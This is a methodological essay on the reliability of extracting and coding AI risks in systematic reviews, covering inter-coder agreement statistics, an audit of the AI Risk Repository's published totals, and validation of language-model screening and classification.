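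Slattery and colleagues measured agreement only on which documents to include, which is probably easier than deciding which risks to extract or how to code them. They accept that duplicate extraction and coding would reduce the risk of bias or error. They also say they have not tested whether independent users can reliably categorise new risks, and they recommend a study with coders from outside the team.

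One author coded all 777 entries in the first version against the taxonomy of harms. This probably made the coding more consistent, because one person tends to interpret a term like "toxic content" the same way each time. But if that interpretation was unusual, it affected every entry, and only another coder could have revealed the problem.

The team learned from comparing coders while it developed the taxonomy of causes. For example, it renamed the option "unclear" to "ambiguous" because coders could confuse "unclear" with "unintentional". If these coders worked on the same entries, the team could have calculated how often they agreed, and that figure would have been useful even from a small sample.

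### One passage, several possible counts

Imagine that a report on AI contains this sentence:

> A chatbot may leak a patient's medical history or invent false details about it, and either could cause the patient to lose a job or an insurance policy.

An extractor could fairly record one risk, two or four:

- **One:** chatbots mishandle medical information.
- **Two:** chatbots leak medical information, and chatbots invent it.
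- **Four:** a leak costs someone a job, a leak costs someone insurance, an invention costs someone a job, and an invention costs someone insurance.

Recording the sentence as a single entry stays closest to the original text. Splitting it into two entries separates faults that engineers would fix in different ways, and splitting it into four might suit a regulator who deals with employment and insurance under different laws.

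This choice affects which subdomains the report counts towards, as well as the total. The Repository's coders put each entry in its single most relevant subdomain, so a combined entry would probably go under privacy, and the report wouldn't be counted as covering false information. With two or four entries, it would count towards both subdomains. Combining different risks in one entry can therefore change the share of documents that mention a risk, although splitting a category doesn't.

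The Repository team mostly avoided the problem by copying each document's own categories and subcategories. Two people who follow this rule should get almost the same list from a document with clear headings, such as Weidinger's taxonomy. The rule helps less with long paragraphs or headings that cover several risks.

Two of the entries quoted earlier show the difficulty. The entry on generative models combines electricity, cooling water and rare metals, and the entry on privacy combines data collection, data processing and the conclusions a system draws. A team with a different rule could reasonably have split these two entries into six.

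### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Reviewers can measure how well two coders agree when both have coded the same list of entries, for example by deciding whether an AI system or a human causes each of 100 risks.

| | Coder B: AI | Coder B: human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: AI | 40 | 12 | 52 |
| Coder A: human | 13 | 35 | 48 |
| Total | 53 | 47 | 100 |

They agree on 75 risks. But with only two options, they would have agreed on about half by guessing. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

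$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each coder used each category. In this example,

$$p_e = (0.52 \times 0.53) + (0.48 \times 0.47) \approx 0.50 \qquad \kappa \approx \frac{0.75 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.50$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. These coders achieved about half of the agreement possible beyond chance, which is "moderate" by a common rule of thumb. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 100 risks. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.67, and halving that width would take 400 risks.

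Chance agreement falls as the number of categories rises. If two coders used each of the Repository's 24 subdomains about as often as its team did, they would agree by chance on about 5% of entries, so 75% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.74. Basic kappa also counts all disagreements equally, so coding disinformation as misinformation lowers it as much as coding it as environmental harm. Reviewers can give partial credit when coders choose similar categories, or report kappa for the seven domains as well as the 24 subdomains.

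Two teams would probably disagree more often over some pairs of subdomains than others. The Repository's definitions of "AI pursuing its own goals" and "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" both mention deception, situational awareness and self-proliferation. An entry about a system that deceives people to gain resources could go under either.

### What a single number hides

In the example above, coder A blamed AI for 52% of the risks and coder B for 53%, although they disagreed on a quarter of the individual risks. Their disagreements mostly cancelled out, so a reader who wanted only the overall percentage could rely on either coder's figure.

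Now suppose that in all 25 disagreements, coder A chose AI and coder B chose human. They still agree on 75 risks, and kappa rises slightly, to 0.53. But coder A would report that AI causes 65% of the risks, and coder B would report 40%. The Repository's coders attributed 42% of risks to AI and 38% to humans, so a slight leaning in one coder could reverse the order. Reviewers should therefore publish the full table of agreements and disagreements as well as kappa.

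A second coder would also help to explain mixed results. Of the entries about loss of human agency, the team attributed 26% to humans, 24% to AI and 50% to something else or to no clear cause. Slattery and colleagues suggest that a spread like this means either the literature is less consistent about the risk or the risk is more complex. It could also mean that the coding rules were hard to apply, so similar entries ended up under different causes. If two people working separately coded most entries the same way, readers could be more confident that the variation came from the documents.

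### Why 91% agreement in screening proves little

Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when nearly every record is irrelevant. If two people screen the same 1,000 records and each accepts ten, with only five in common, they agree on 990 records, or 99%, but each has rejected half of what the other accepted. Kappa is about 0.49, almost the same as for the two coders who agreed on 75% of risks.

Slattery and colleagues don't say how many of the 23 trial records each screener accepted, so their 91% could have arisen in very different ways:

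| Both rejected | Both accepted | Accepted by one person only | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0 | 2 (one each) | 91% | −0.05 |
| 19 | 2 | 2 (one each) | 91% | 0.62 |

In the first case, the screeners' agreement measured by kappa was slightly worse than chance, even though they correctly rejected 21 irrelevant papers. Kappa becomes unstable when almost everything belongs in one category. For screening, it is clearer to report how many records both people accepted out of all those that either accepted. In the example with 1,000 records, this is five out of 15.

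The full texts would have made a much better test of agreement. The team accepted 43 of 91, so two reviewers could not have agreed on nearly all of them simply by rejecting everything. A second reading of all 91 would have taken perhaps a week or two and covered the borderline documents that matter most.

### Why kappa can't measure disagreement over boundaries

Kappa requires two people to label the same items, but two extractors working separately create different items. Suppose one makes 20 entries from a report, the other makes 30, and 15 match exactly. Reviewers can't calculate kappa from these counts, because nobody can count the risks that both people correctly left out.

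They can instead calculate the share of all entries that match:

$$\frac{2 \times 15}{20 + 30} = 60\%$$

Even this figure mixes two kinds of disagreement. Perhaps the second extractor split five of the first extractor's entries in half, which would account for ten of the unmatched entries, and found five risks that the first extractor had missed. The splits affect counts, and reviewers can undo many of them later by merging equivalent entries. The missed risks are more serious because recovering them requires rereading the report. Reviewers should report splits and missed risks separately.

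One practical solution is for two people to extract risks separately, agree on a single list, and then each code it without seeing the other's choices. If the reviewers publish only the kappa from the coding stage, though, readers will not learn how much the extractors disagreed about which risks to list.

### How often medical reviewers make extraction errors

Medical researchers have tested extraction more than AI risk researchers have, but still not much. *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) found only six relevant studies, with error rates of up to 50%.

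In one of the six, Gøtzsche and colleagues rechecked two trials from each of 27 meta-analyses. In 63% of the meta-analyses, at least one of the two results was wrong by more than 0.1 standard deviations. They then examined ten of the affected meta-analyses in full, and in seven the pooled result was also wrong by more than 0.1 standard deviations.

Experience is of limited help in extracting data. Horton and colleagues found that people with little, moderate and substantial experience all made errors in roughly a quarter of the data, although the least experienced generally worked more slowly. Tendal and colleagues compared people's extractions with one another and found somewhat more benefit from experience. Pairs of experienced methodologists agreed to within 0.1 standard deviations on 61% of trials, against 46% for pairs of PhD students, but the methodologists agreed on only 33% of the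 pooled results.

In *Comparison of single versus double data extraction*, Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues used 30 trials of melatonin for sleep disorders to test whether a second extractor is worth the extra effort. Two reviewers extracted the data independently and then resolved their differences, while in a second pair one person extracted the data and the other verified it. The reviewers did not know the hypothesis, and the researchers compared both pairs' final data with a reference set.

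In a 2006 study, having one reviewer extract data and a second check it produced about 22% more errors than full double extraction, which took 49 minutes longer on average. The final data from the two pairs of reviewers agreed only 28% of the time. But the pooled effects hardly differed, and in six meta-analyses neither method's result differed significantly from the reference result.

Double extraction doesn't remove every error either. *Double data extraction was insufficient for minimizing errors in evidence synthesis* (2024) reports this finding from a randomised trial with 100 postgraduate students.

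Research on extraction errors contains a few apparent errors itself. Mathes and colleagues give the size of a study by Jones and colleagues as 42 reviews in their text and 34 in a table. They report that half of the reviews contained errors, whereas *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* gives 20 out of 34, or 59%, for what seems to be the same study. Mathes and colleagues also call Buscemi's 22% a relative difference in a table and a risk difference in the text. If double extraction made errors in 20% of items, a relative difference of 22% would mean an error rate of about 24% when one person extracts and another verifies, while a risk difference of 22% would mean about 42%. Mathes and colleagues had one person extract and another verify in their own review. None of this undermines their main conclusions, but it shows how easily careful people make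 such mistakes.

### Does the medical evidence apply to lists of risks?

A person extracting data for a medical review usually looks for a number that has a correct value. *A case study of binary outcome data extraction* distinguishes recording that number wrongly from selecting different data from the same study, where both choices may be defensible. The researchers compared three reviews of hip replacement that included the same eight studies. Taking their own review as the standard, they found that the other two had inaccurate data in 8–17% of cases, depending on the outcome, and had selected different data in 8–42%.

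Extraction from AI risk documents probably involves fewer inaccuracies than extraction from trial reports, because copying a heading correctly is easier than working out a standard deviation from a badly reported trial. But extractors will probably differ more in what they select. They may have to decide how many risks a sentence contains, as with the sentence about the chatbot, and trial reports rarely require that kind of decision about results.

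Every decision about what counts as a separate risk changes the total, so it is only partly reassuring that extraction errors in medical reviews often have little effect on the conclusions. Medical reviews can average results across trials, and small errors in a few trials may hardly change an average. Another team would probably still find that most broad frameworks mention discrimination and privacy, because authors usually give these risks their own headings, but it would be surprising if the team also found anything close to 1,725 entries.

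Mathes and colleagues think reviewers can save time by limiting double extraction to the critical data. In AI risk reviews, those are the boundaries and categories of the risks. One person can copy the names and descriptions, and another can check them fairly quickly if each entry has a page number. A language model might also act as a cheap second coder if it proved reliable enough.

### A small audit of the Repository's totals

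Readers can check whether the published numbers add up, though not every coding decision. The table below covers the taxonomy of causes in three versions of the paper.

| Documents | Entries | Coded | Too unclear to code | Discarded as not a risk | Not accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 (2024) | 777 | 668 | 65 | 43 | 1 |
| 65 (2025) | 1,612 | 1,390 | 135 | 87 | 0 |
| 74 (2026) | 1,725 | 1,480 | 136 | 87 | 22 |

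In the 2026 version, the three groups add up to 1,703, which is 22 fewer than the total, and the paper's supplement doesn't explain the difference. The gap appeared with the last update, which added 113 entries to the total but only 91 to the three groups. The number of discarded entries stayed at 87, so the team may have forgotten to update it. The 22 entries could also be ones that nobody had coded yet. The public database has a row for each entry, so the team could probably settle the question in a few minutes.

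The 22 missing entries make up 1.3% of the total, too few to seriously affect the results. Even if all of them described risks caused by humans, the human share would rise only from 38% to about 39%.

Other small inconsistencies point to numbers that people updated by hand:

- The 2026 paper gives the share of risks that humans cause as 38% in one place and 37% in another.
- Its supplement reports risks that arise before deployment in 46 of 74 documents and calls this 59%, when it is 62%.
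- The 2025 version reports that the broadest document covers 19 of 24 subdomains and calls this 70%, when it is 79%. In the first version the highest coverage was 16 of 23, which is 70%, so someone may have updated the count and left the old percentage.

The highest number of subdomains covered by a single document rose from 19 in the 2025 version to 20 in the 2026 version, but none of the nine documents added in between covers more than 15, so either the team recoded an older document or one of the two figures is wrong. Recoding is a normal part of maintaining a database, but readers need a record of it to tell a correction from a mistake.

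### Why a citation needs a version

The Repository's size could be cited as 777 entries or 1,725, depending on the version. If two articles cite different versions without saying so, a reader comparing them could mistake the database's growth for the discovery of hundreds of new risks.

The date of an article doesn't reliably identify the version of the database it used. In December 2024 the MIT AI Risk Initiative planned quarterly updates, but the next two came four and twelve months later. Its December 2025 announcement of version 4 gives the size of the database as over 1,700 risks near the top, but as over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks further down. The Initiative also counts about 200 new categories in that update, while the papers show a rise of 113, perhaps because the team removed some older entries or counted the new ones differently.

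A citation should give the version number, its release date, and the number of documents and entries. "Version 4, December 2025, 74 documents, 1,725 entries" is enough for readers to notice when two figures come from different databases.

### What a repeatable extraction has to publish

Another team can test an extraction only if the reviewers publish enough for it to follow the same steps. The most important items are these:

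| Item | What another team can do with it | What the Repository offers |
|---|---|---|
| A rule for boundaries, with worked examples | Divide the same text into the same risks | A general rule to copy the authors' categories and subcategories |
| A page reference for every entry | Find the passage and look for missed risks nearby | Page numbers |
| A codebook with definitions and rules for close calls | Choose the same category for the same reason | Definitions and detailed descriptions, with some rules |
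| Both coders' raw decisions | Calculate kappa and see which categories people confuse | Final codes from one reviewer |
| A dated copy of the database | Reproduce the published figures | Numbered releases |

The boundary rule needs the most work. Reviewers could, for example, tell extractors to make one entry for each distinct behaviour of an AI system, however many consequences it has. The sentence about the chatbot would then always produce two entries. Other rules could work just as well, as long as everyone follows the same one.

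The Repository's codebook gives rules for some borderline cases. Its detailed descriptions place false information under misinformation only if nobody intended harm, and usually place autonomous weapons under malicious use. But in many other cases, coders must use their own judgment to follow the general instruction to choose the "most relevant" category.

Reviewers should save each coder's decisions before the coders discuss them. If the reviewers save only the codes agreed on afterwards, readers can't tell how often the coders first disagreed or which decisions were difficult.

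Two outsiders could run a useful test with little work. They could extract risks from ten randomly chosen documents, which would contain about 230 entries at the Repository's average, and then separately code the same 400 existing entries. At two minutes per entry, the coding would take each person about 13 hours.

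## How reliable are language models at extracting and coding risks?

At two minutes per entry, one person would need more than 57 hours to code all 1,725 entries in the AI Risk Repository. *ARISMA* cites a psychiatric review in which GPT-4 screened about 110 records a minute, and at that rate a model would process the whole Repository in about 16 minutes. The saving is so large that reviewers will want to use models even if they make some mistakes. Whether they should depends on how often the models make mistakes and whether anyone would notice, both of which vary a lot by task.

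### Finding and screening documents

Several members of the Repository team have since used language models in *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study of which of the Repository's 24 risks large companies publicly acknowledge. The researchers sampled 200 of the world's largest companies and searched their websites through Google. Agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then searched the web on their own for documents that the first search had missed.

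The agents supplied 82 of the 539 documents in the final set (15%), so they were useful as a second search. It is harder to tell how many documents both searches missed. The team emailed 173 companies to ask for corrections and additions. Only 16 replied, and none of the 539 documents is listed as coming from a company's reply. This is mildly reassuring, but a company with a missing document may have ignored the email.

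Models seem less dependable at writing search strings. *ARISMA* describes a test in which a model trained on 10,346 searches from the PROSPERO register wrote new ones with a median recall of 85%. Librarians thought these searches could be a useful starting point but needed checking. *ARISMA* therefore tells reviewers to test a model's search string on a set of documents it must find, and to fix the string if it misses any.

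Saeri and colleagues had a model screen 13,999 search results and recommend whether to include each one. Its recommendations matched human decisions in 80% of 86 cases. That figure is hard to interpret because the team included fewer than one result in 20, so rejecting everything would have scored at least 95% on a sample with the same mix. The team may have tested a more balanced sample. A person made every final decision, reading the recommended inclusions in full and scanning the recommended exclusions for mistakes.

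*ARISMA* also cites much better screening results. In a review of opioid policies, GPT-4 recommended excluding 41,742 of 43,480 articles, and the final test found no wrongful exclusions, with an upper confidence bound of 5%. In another review, GPT-4o with refined prompts kept every study that people included and cut the simulated workload by 65–85%. Both models are old, so newer ones may well do better. But other tests in the same literature found only poor to moderate screening performance, especially when the prompts weren't tuned to the topic.

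### Extracting risks from a document

*Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* tried using language models to extract measures against AI risk from 13 frameworks and compared the results with an author's manual extraction from the same documents. The models sometimes invented measures, combined several into one, or left some out. The study therefore judged them too unreliable and used manual extraction for all 831 measures.

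Invented entries are the easiest of these errors to catch. If the model must quote the document for each entry, a simple program can check whether the quotation appears there. Combined entries distort counts, but a reader who notices one can split it. Omissions are the most serious, because a reviewer can find them only by rereading the document, which the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

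Saeri and colleagues avoided much of this problem by giving the model passages instead of whole reports. A program searched each document for 165 terms, such as "AI", "deepfake" and "algorithmic bias", and copied up to 2,000 characters around each match, which produced 7,085 passages. GPT-5.2 then decided whether each passage acknowledged a risk and which one, and gave a supporting quotation. This method prevents the model from skipping a page of a long report, but the model can still misjudge a passage.

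The method suits company reports, where researchers mostly want to know whether a company mentions a risk. It would help much less with risk frameworks, where nearly every passage mentions AI and the hard part is deciding where one risk ends and the next begins.

A clearer instruction might help with that decision. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), the prompt for coding research papers instructs the model to name recognisable risks, avoiding both generic codes like "AI risk" and codes that fit only one paper. The model must also identify whether the paper endorses, contests or merely describes each risk. Reviewers of frameworks could usefully copy this second instruction. Hagendorff's doubts about whether language models help people create pathogens would then be coded as contesting that risk rather than as another warning about it.

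### Coding what companies write

Saeri and colleagues tested GPT-5.2's coding on a random sample of 500 passages that people also coded independently. They compared the model's codes with each person's, and also checked how closely the people's codes matched one another.

| Question | Measure | Model and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the passage acknowledge any AI risk? | Kappa | 0.64–0.88 | 0.43–0.72 |
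| Which of the 24 risks does it acknowledge? | Mean Jaccard similarity | 0.51–0.76 | 0.48–0.64 |

Jaccard similarity compares two sets of labels by dividing the number that they share by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If the model labels a passage with discrimination, privacy and fraud, and a person chooses only the first two, the similarity is 2/3.

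An accurate model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a right answer, the model always gives it, and two people each give it 85% of the time. The model then agrees with each person 85% of the time. If the people's mistakes are independent, they agree with each other only about 75% of the time ($0.85^2 + 0.15^2$).

The same pattern could arise if the model makes the same mistakes as most coders. The ranges in the table also overlap. The pattern is still good evidence that GPT-5.2 was at least roughly as reliable as another person at this task, and much stronger evidence than any the Repository team published about its own human coding.

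The evidence is weaker for rare risks. The paper's most striking finding is that almost no company acknowledges the risks that experts consider most severe, such as competition between developers. If 1% of passages mentioned such a risk, a sample of 500 would contain about five such passages, too few to estimate how often the model misses the risk. A person reviewed the model's classifications for every company and risk, which should have removed most false alarms. But the reviewer was less likely to notice passages the model had wrongly labelled as containing no risk, and these omissions would make companies appear to acknowledge fewer risks than they do.

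### The AI Risk Observatory

In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) applied a similar method to 9,821 annual reports from UK-listed companies. Gemini 3 Flash labelled 24,189 passages that mention AI. They tested it on 474 passages that a person had also labelled.

The model found nearly all the passages that should have been labelled, but it also applied labels too often. Recall divided by precision is the number of passages the model labelled for each passage that should have had the label.

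| Label | Precision | Recall | Passages labelled per true case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company uses AI | 0.57 | 0.97 | 1.70 |
| AI poses a risk | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.18 |
| The company names or relies on an outside AI provider | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1.36 |

These errors probably don't change the main result. The share of reports that mention AI risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025, and a steady overcount of 18% can't produce a fifteenfold rise. The test passages came from large companies' reports from 2023 and 2024, however, so the error rate could have been different in 2020. Comparisons between labels are less reliable. Jaworski and Sutton describe risk as nearly level with adoption, at 41.2% and 45.2% of reports in 2025, but the model overcounts adoption much more than risk, so risk could actually be the more common of the two.

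In the test, the model applied the label for actual harm caused by AI to 40 of the 474 passages, all of them wrongly. Yet across all 9,821 reports, it applied the label to only nine passages, five of which described real incidents. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the classifier or its settings changed between the test and the full run. If so, the other error rates from the test may not apply to the published data either. A team that changes the classifier or its settings after a test should repeat the test.

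The test's answer key also had a weakness. One person labelled the passages, then reviewed every disagreement with the model and decided which label was right. They did not recheck passages where their label matched the model's, so any shared mistakes stayed in the key. Someone who sees a plausible answer from a model may also accept it too quickly, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

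Agreement was much lower on finer distinctions, with a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.33 for the ten categories of risk, compared with 0.73 for the basic labels. Jaworski and Sutton attribute much of this gap to the model assigning more labels than the person did, many of them valid. That is plausible, but without a second person's labels, nobody can tell whether 0.33 is poor or close to the agreement two people would reach.

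They also found a model useful for checking whether their taxonomy was missing any themes, which doesn't require it to be right about each passage. They gave it 100 mentions of risk without any list of categories. It classified 96 of them and produced 107 different labels, which the researchers grouped by hand into broad themes. No theme fell outside their existing taxonomy. The Repository team could easily run the same check on the entries it left uncoded, preferably with someone from outside the team grouping the labels, since people tend to see the categories they already have.

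### Mapping a thousand governance documents

*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) piloted the use of language models to classify more than 950 documents from the AGORA archive under the Repository's taxonomy. According to CSET, the team compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest.

Six documents are enough to rule out a very poor model, but too few to measure how well a good one will perform on the rest of the archive. If 1% of the documents in AGORA cover the welfare of AI systems, a random six have about a 6% chance of including even one of them, so the pilot could show almost nothing about how a model handles the rarest risks. Choosing the best of five models on the same six documents also tends to overstate that model's performance, because part of its lead may come from luck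 with those documents. The team would need to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 on new documents to find out how well it performs.

CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced an update in April that covers more than 1,000 documents. According to a newsletter summary by learnbydoingwithsteven (2026), the team replaced its five-point scale for how well a document covers a risk with three options (no, minimal or good coverage) and rewrote the prompts to make the model less overconfident.

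A shorter scale is sensible because few people could consistently distinguish a 3 from a 4. But it raises chance agreement from 20% to 33% for two raters who choose at random, so any comparison of the old and new versions would have to correct for this.

The best-documented error concerns "governance failure", the Repository's subdomain for regulation and oversight that can't keep up with AI. The model tends to code documents as covering this risk when they use broad terms like "risk management". Nearly every law about AI contains such language, so governance failure came out as one of the most covered risks in the archive.

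The MIT AI Risk Initiative's map ranks governance failure among the five most covered risks. On an earlier page about the map, the Initiative warned readers not to use this finding because the model did not interpret governance failure reliably enough. Its later page keeps the ranking but replaces that warning with a general one that the model overstates coverage when text contains governance-related language. The earlier warning was more useful because it identified which result readers should ignore.

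Models disagree partly because it is ambiguous whether a document "addresses" a risk. A law that creates an oversight board may not mention the danger of weak oversight, yet one could fairly say that the law addresses it. People might disagree about this as much as models do. A stricter rule would reduce the ambiguity. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that compares 21 governance documents, scores documents on what they require, not on what they imply. Aspirational language in a preamble scores at most 1 on a scale from 0 to 3. This rule probably undercounts coverage, as its author intended, but a second coder could apply it more easily.

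The newsletter also reports that the model has trouble distinguishing deployment from later operation and monitoring, and often applies these stages too broadly. On its page about lifecycle stages, the MIT AI Risk Initiative finds that documents mention risks most often at deployment and during operation. It infers that governments favour late controls over early intervention, and recommends more attention to data collection. The inference may be right, but a model that overuses the late stages would produce the same pattern.

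The model also relies heavily on explicit industry terms, so it could miss that a general AI law applies to hotels if the law doesn't mention them. Accommodation and food services are among the least covered sectors on the map.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* describes its patterns as indicative and says that the team uses spot-checks to find mistakes while a systematic validation study continues. Spot-checks are a good way to improve a prompt, but they don't give an error rate unless the team picks the documents at random and counts correct classifications as well as mistakes. Until the study is finished, the map is best used to find documents worth reading, and the order of two closely ranked risks means very little.

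### Does success with medical trials carry over?

Some of the strongest medical results come from otto-SR, a system that Cao and colleagues described in 2025. It used GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction. Its extraction was 93% accurate, compared with 80% for people, and its screening found 97% of the relevant studies, compared with 82% for people.

Questions about conceptual texts often have no single correct answer, unlike most questions about trial data. Whether a paragraph about "responsible oversight" covers governance failure is a matter of interpretation, so 93% accuracy would not mean the same thing for this kind of coding as it does for extracting trial data.

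Evidence from outside medicine suggests that models do best when someone can check the answer. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026), a study of the files that give instructions to AI coding agents, found models most useful for well-defined tasks, such as checking whether one piece of software imports another, and least useful for judging what a writer intended. Models also seem able to sort text into broad categories. In *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025), a model sorted 200 Reddit posts about chatbots into seven categories from NIST and matched the agreed human label 87% of the time.

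The drop from 0.73 to 0.33 in the AI Risk Observatory fits this pattern, but it is partly due to the number of options, since people would also agree less often on ten overlapping categories than on a few simple ones. The fairest standard for conceptual texts is therefore how well two people agree, and GPT-5.2 met that standard on company reports.

The models' success in medicine partly carries over. A current model can probably code short passages against well-defined categories about as well as a second person. The evidence that one can extract risks from a framework unsupervised is much weaker. Models failed the closest test of this, in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, but they dated from 2025 or earlier, and newer models might pass.

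There is also some evidence against letting models write the synthesis. *ARISMA* cites research in which models' summaries of scientific work were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to contain overly broad generalisations. Some models overgeneralised in 26–73% of cases. This is a particular danger for reviews of AI risk, where a small change of wording can turn "few frameworks mention this risk" into "researchers have neglected this risk".

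### Why repeated runs can share one error

A team without time for human coding might run a model five times and take the most common answer. This works well if the mistakes are independent. With a 10% error rate, the chance that at least three of five runs are wrong is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.1)^k(0.9)^{5-k} \approx 0.9\%$$

But the runs aren't independent. A model that mistakes the phrase "risk management" for a sign of governance failure will probably do so every time, because the training and prompt are the same in each run. If all its mistakes were like this, the five runs would all agree and the error rate would still be 10%. Repeated runs reveal only the cases where the model's answer varies.

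Using several models improves reliability somewhat, but they are trained on much of the same text and may make the same errors when a definition is ambiguous. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* lists shared errors as a threat to its results. Its first author therefore treated the models' labels as proposals and set every final label, and a second reviewer verified the key checks.

People can share errors too, especially if they wrote the codebook together. An outside coder is a useful check because their mistakes are more likely to be different, and a person is a useful check on a model for the same reason.

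### Designing a validation sample

A useful test needs passages that the model labelled and passages that it didn't, because checking only the labelled ones can't reveal omissions. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to label 6,893 descriptions of responses to AI incidents, and defined accuracy by whether the researchers agreed with one another that a label applied. People who discuss a proposed label may well notice that it is wrong, but they are less likely to think of a label that is missing.

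Suppose a model labels 1,000 of 10,000 passages as mentioning a risk. Reviewers check 100 of these and find that 82 are correct, so about 820 of the 1,000 are real. They also check 300 of the other 9,000 and find three that the model missed, which suggests 90 missed passages in all. Estimated recall is then

$$\frac{820}{820 + 90} \approx 90\%$$

The best estimate of the true total is 910, not 1,000, but it depends partly on just three missed passages in a sample of 300. The 95% confidence interval for the share missed runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so recall could be anywhere from 76% to 98%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the 82. Reviewers who want to claim that companies or governments ignore a risk should spend most of their checking time on the passages the model left unlabelled.

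Reviewers also need to test the model on each category separately. To estimate a precision of around 80% to within ten percentage points, they have to check about 61 passages that the model assigned to the category. Covering all 24 subdomains would take nearly 1,500 passages, so a small team might test only the categories that its main conclusions depend on. For rare risks, the team should check a larger share of the passages that the model assigned to those categories, then adjust for this when calculating overall figures.

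Passages from one document tend to resemble each other, so a sample should cover many documents. The Observatory's 474 passages came from only 15 companies, so they are weaker evidence about other companies than 474 passages from 200 companies would be.

Two people should code the sample separately before either sees the model's answers. Reviewers then learn how often people agree, which they need to know to interpret the model's score. The team can use one sample to improve the prompt, but it should keep another untouched until the prompt is final.

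### What the guidance requires

In 2025, four organisations that publish or support systematic reviews (Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence) issued a joint position statement on AI. They hold reviewers responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI, and ask them to report any use of AI that makes or suggests a judgement. The statement sets out principles, and review teams still have to work out how to follow them.

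*ARISMA* is much more specific. Moghaddam and Alipour drafted it from existing standards and research, then revised it after video consultations with 21 researchers and information specialists. They recruited them mainly through publications on review methods and AI-assisted reviews, so the group was well informed but not representative of review authors in general.

Under *ARISMA*, a team's protocol needs an appendix that names each task, the model and its version, the prompt, the plan for testing it, the rule for human oversight and the conditions for stopping. Later changes need a date and a reason. The requirements become stricter as the model's role grows:

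- **Assistive uses**, such as ranking records or suggesting search terms, are the easiest to justify.
- **Adjudicative uses**, such as classifying documents or judging eligibility, need a test against human decisions.
- **Generative uses**, such as drafting a summary, can produce only drafts based on data that people have already verified.

Coding risks is adjudicative, so the governance map would need a fuller validation than it has so far.

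*PRISMA-LLM* covers what reviewers should report. Zabaleta and Lin based it on 888 papers about automating reviews and on earlier reporting guidelines. Among papers published since 2023, 38% of those about software products reported no evaluation, compared with 9% of those about language models. Of 118 papers on language models that were entirely positive overall, 52% still mentioned that the system was not as reliable or did not perform as well as it needed to, which suggests that people find these tools helpful well before they would trust them to work alone.

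The *PRISMA-LLM* checklist covers the system and its task, its inputs and outputs, human oversight, test results, failures, and the materials needed to repeat the work. It adds five levels of technical detail, from off-the-shelf software to teams of AI agents. The levels measure only complexity, and even a single prompt can do a lot of damage if it excludes documents without human review. Zabaleta and Lin therefore ask for stronger testing whenever a model's output can change the evidence or the conclusions.

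Reviewers could reasonably use *ARISMA* to plan their work and *PRISMA-LLM* to write it up. Neither specifies how much agreement is enough, and *ARISMA*'s test against human decisions is hard to interpret when the humans disagree. A team that codes AI risks should therefore publish the agreement between its human coders next to the model's score, as Saeri and colleagues did. It should also save the model's raw answers, because companies change and withdraw models, so a second team may be unable to run the same one.
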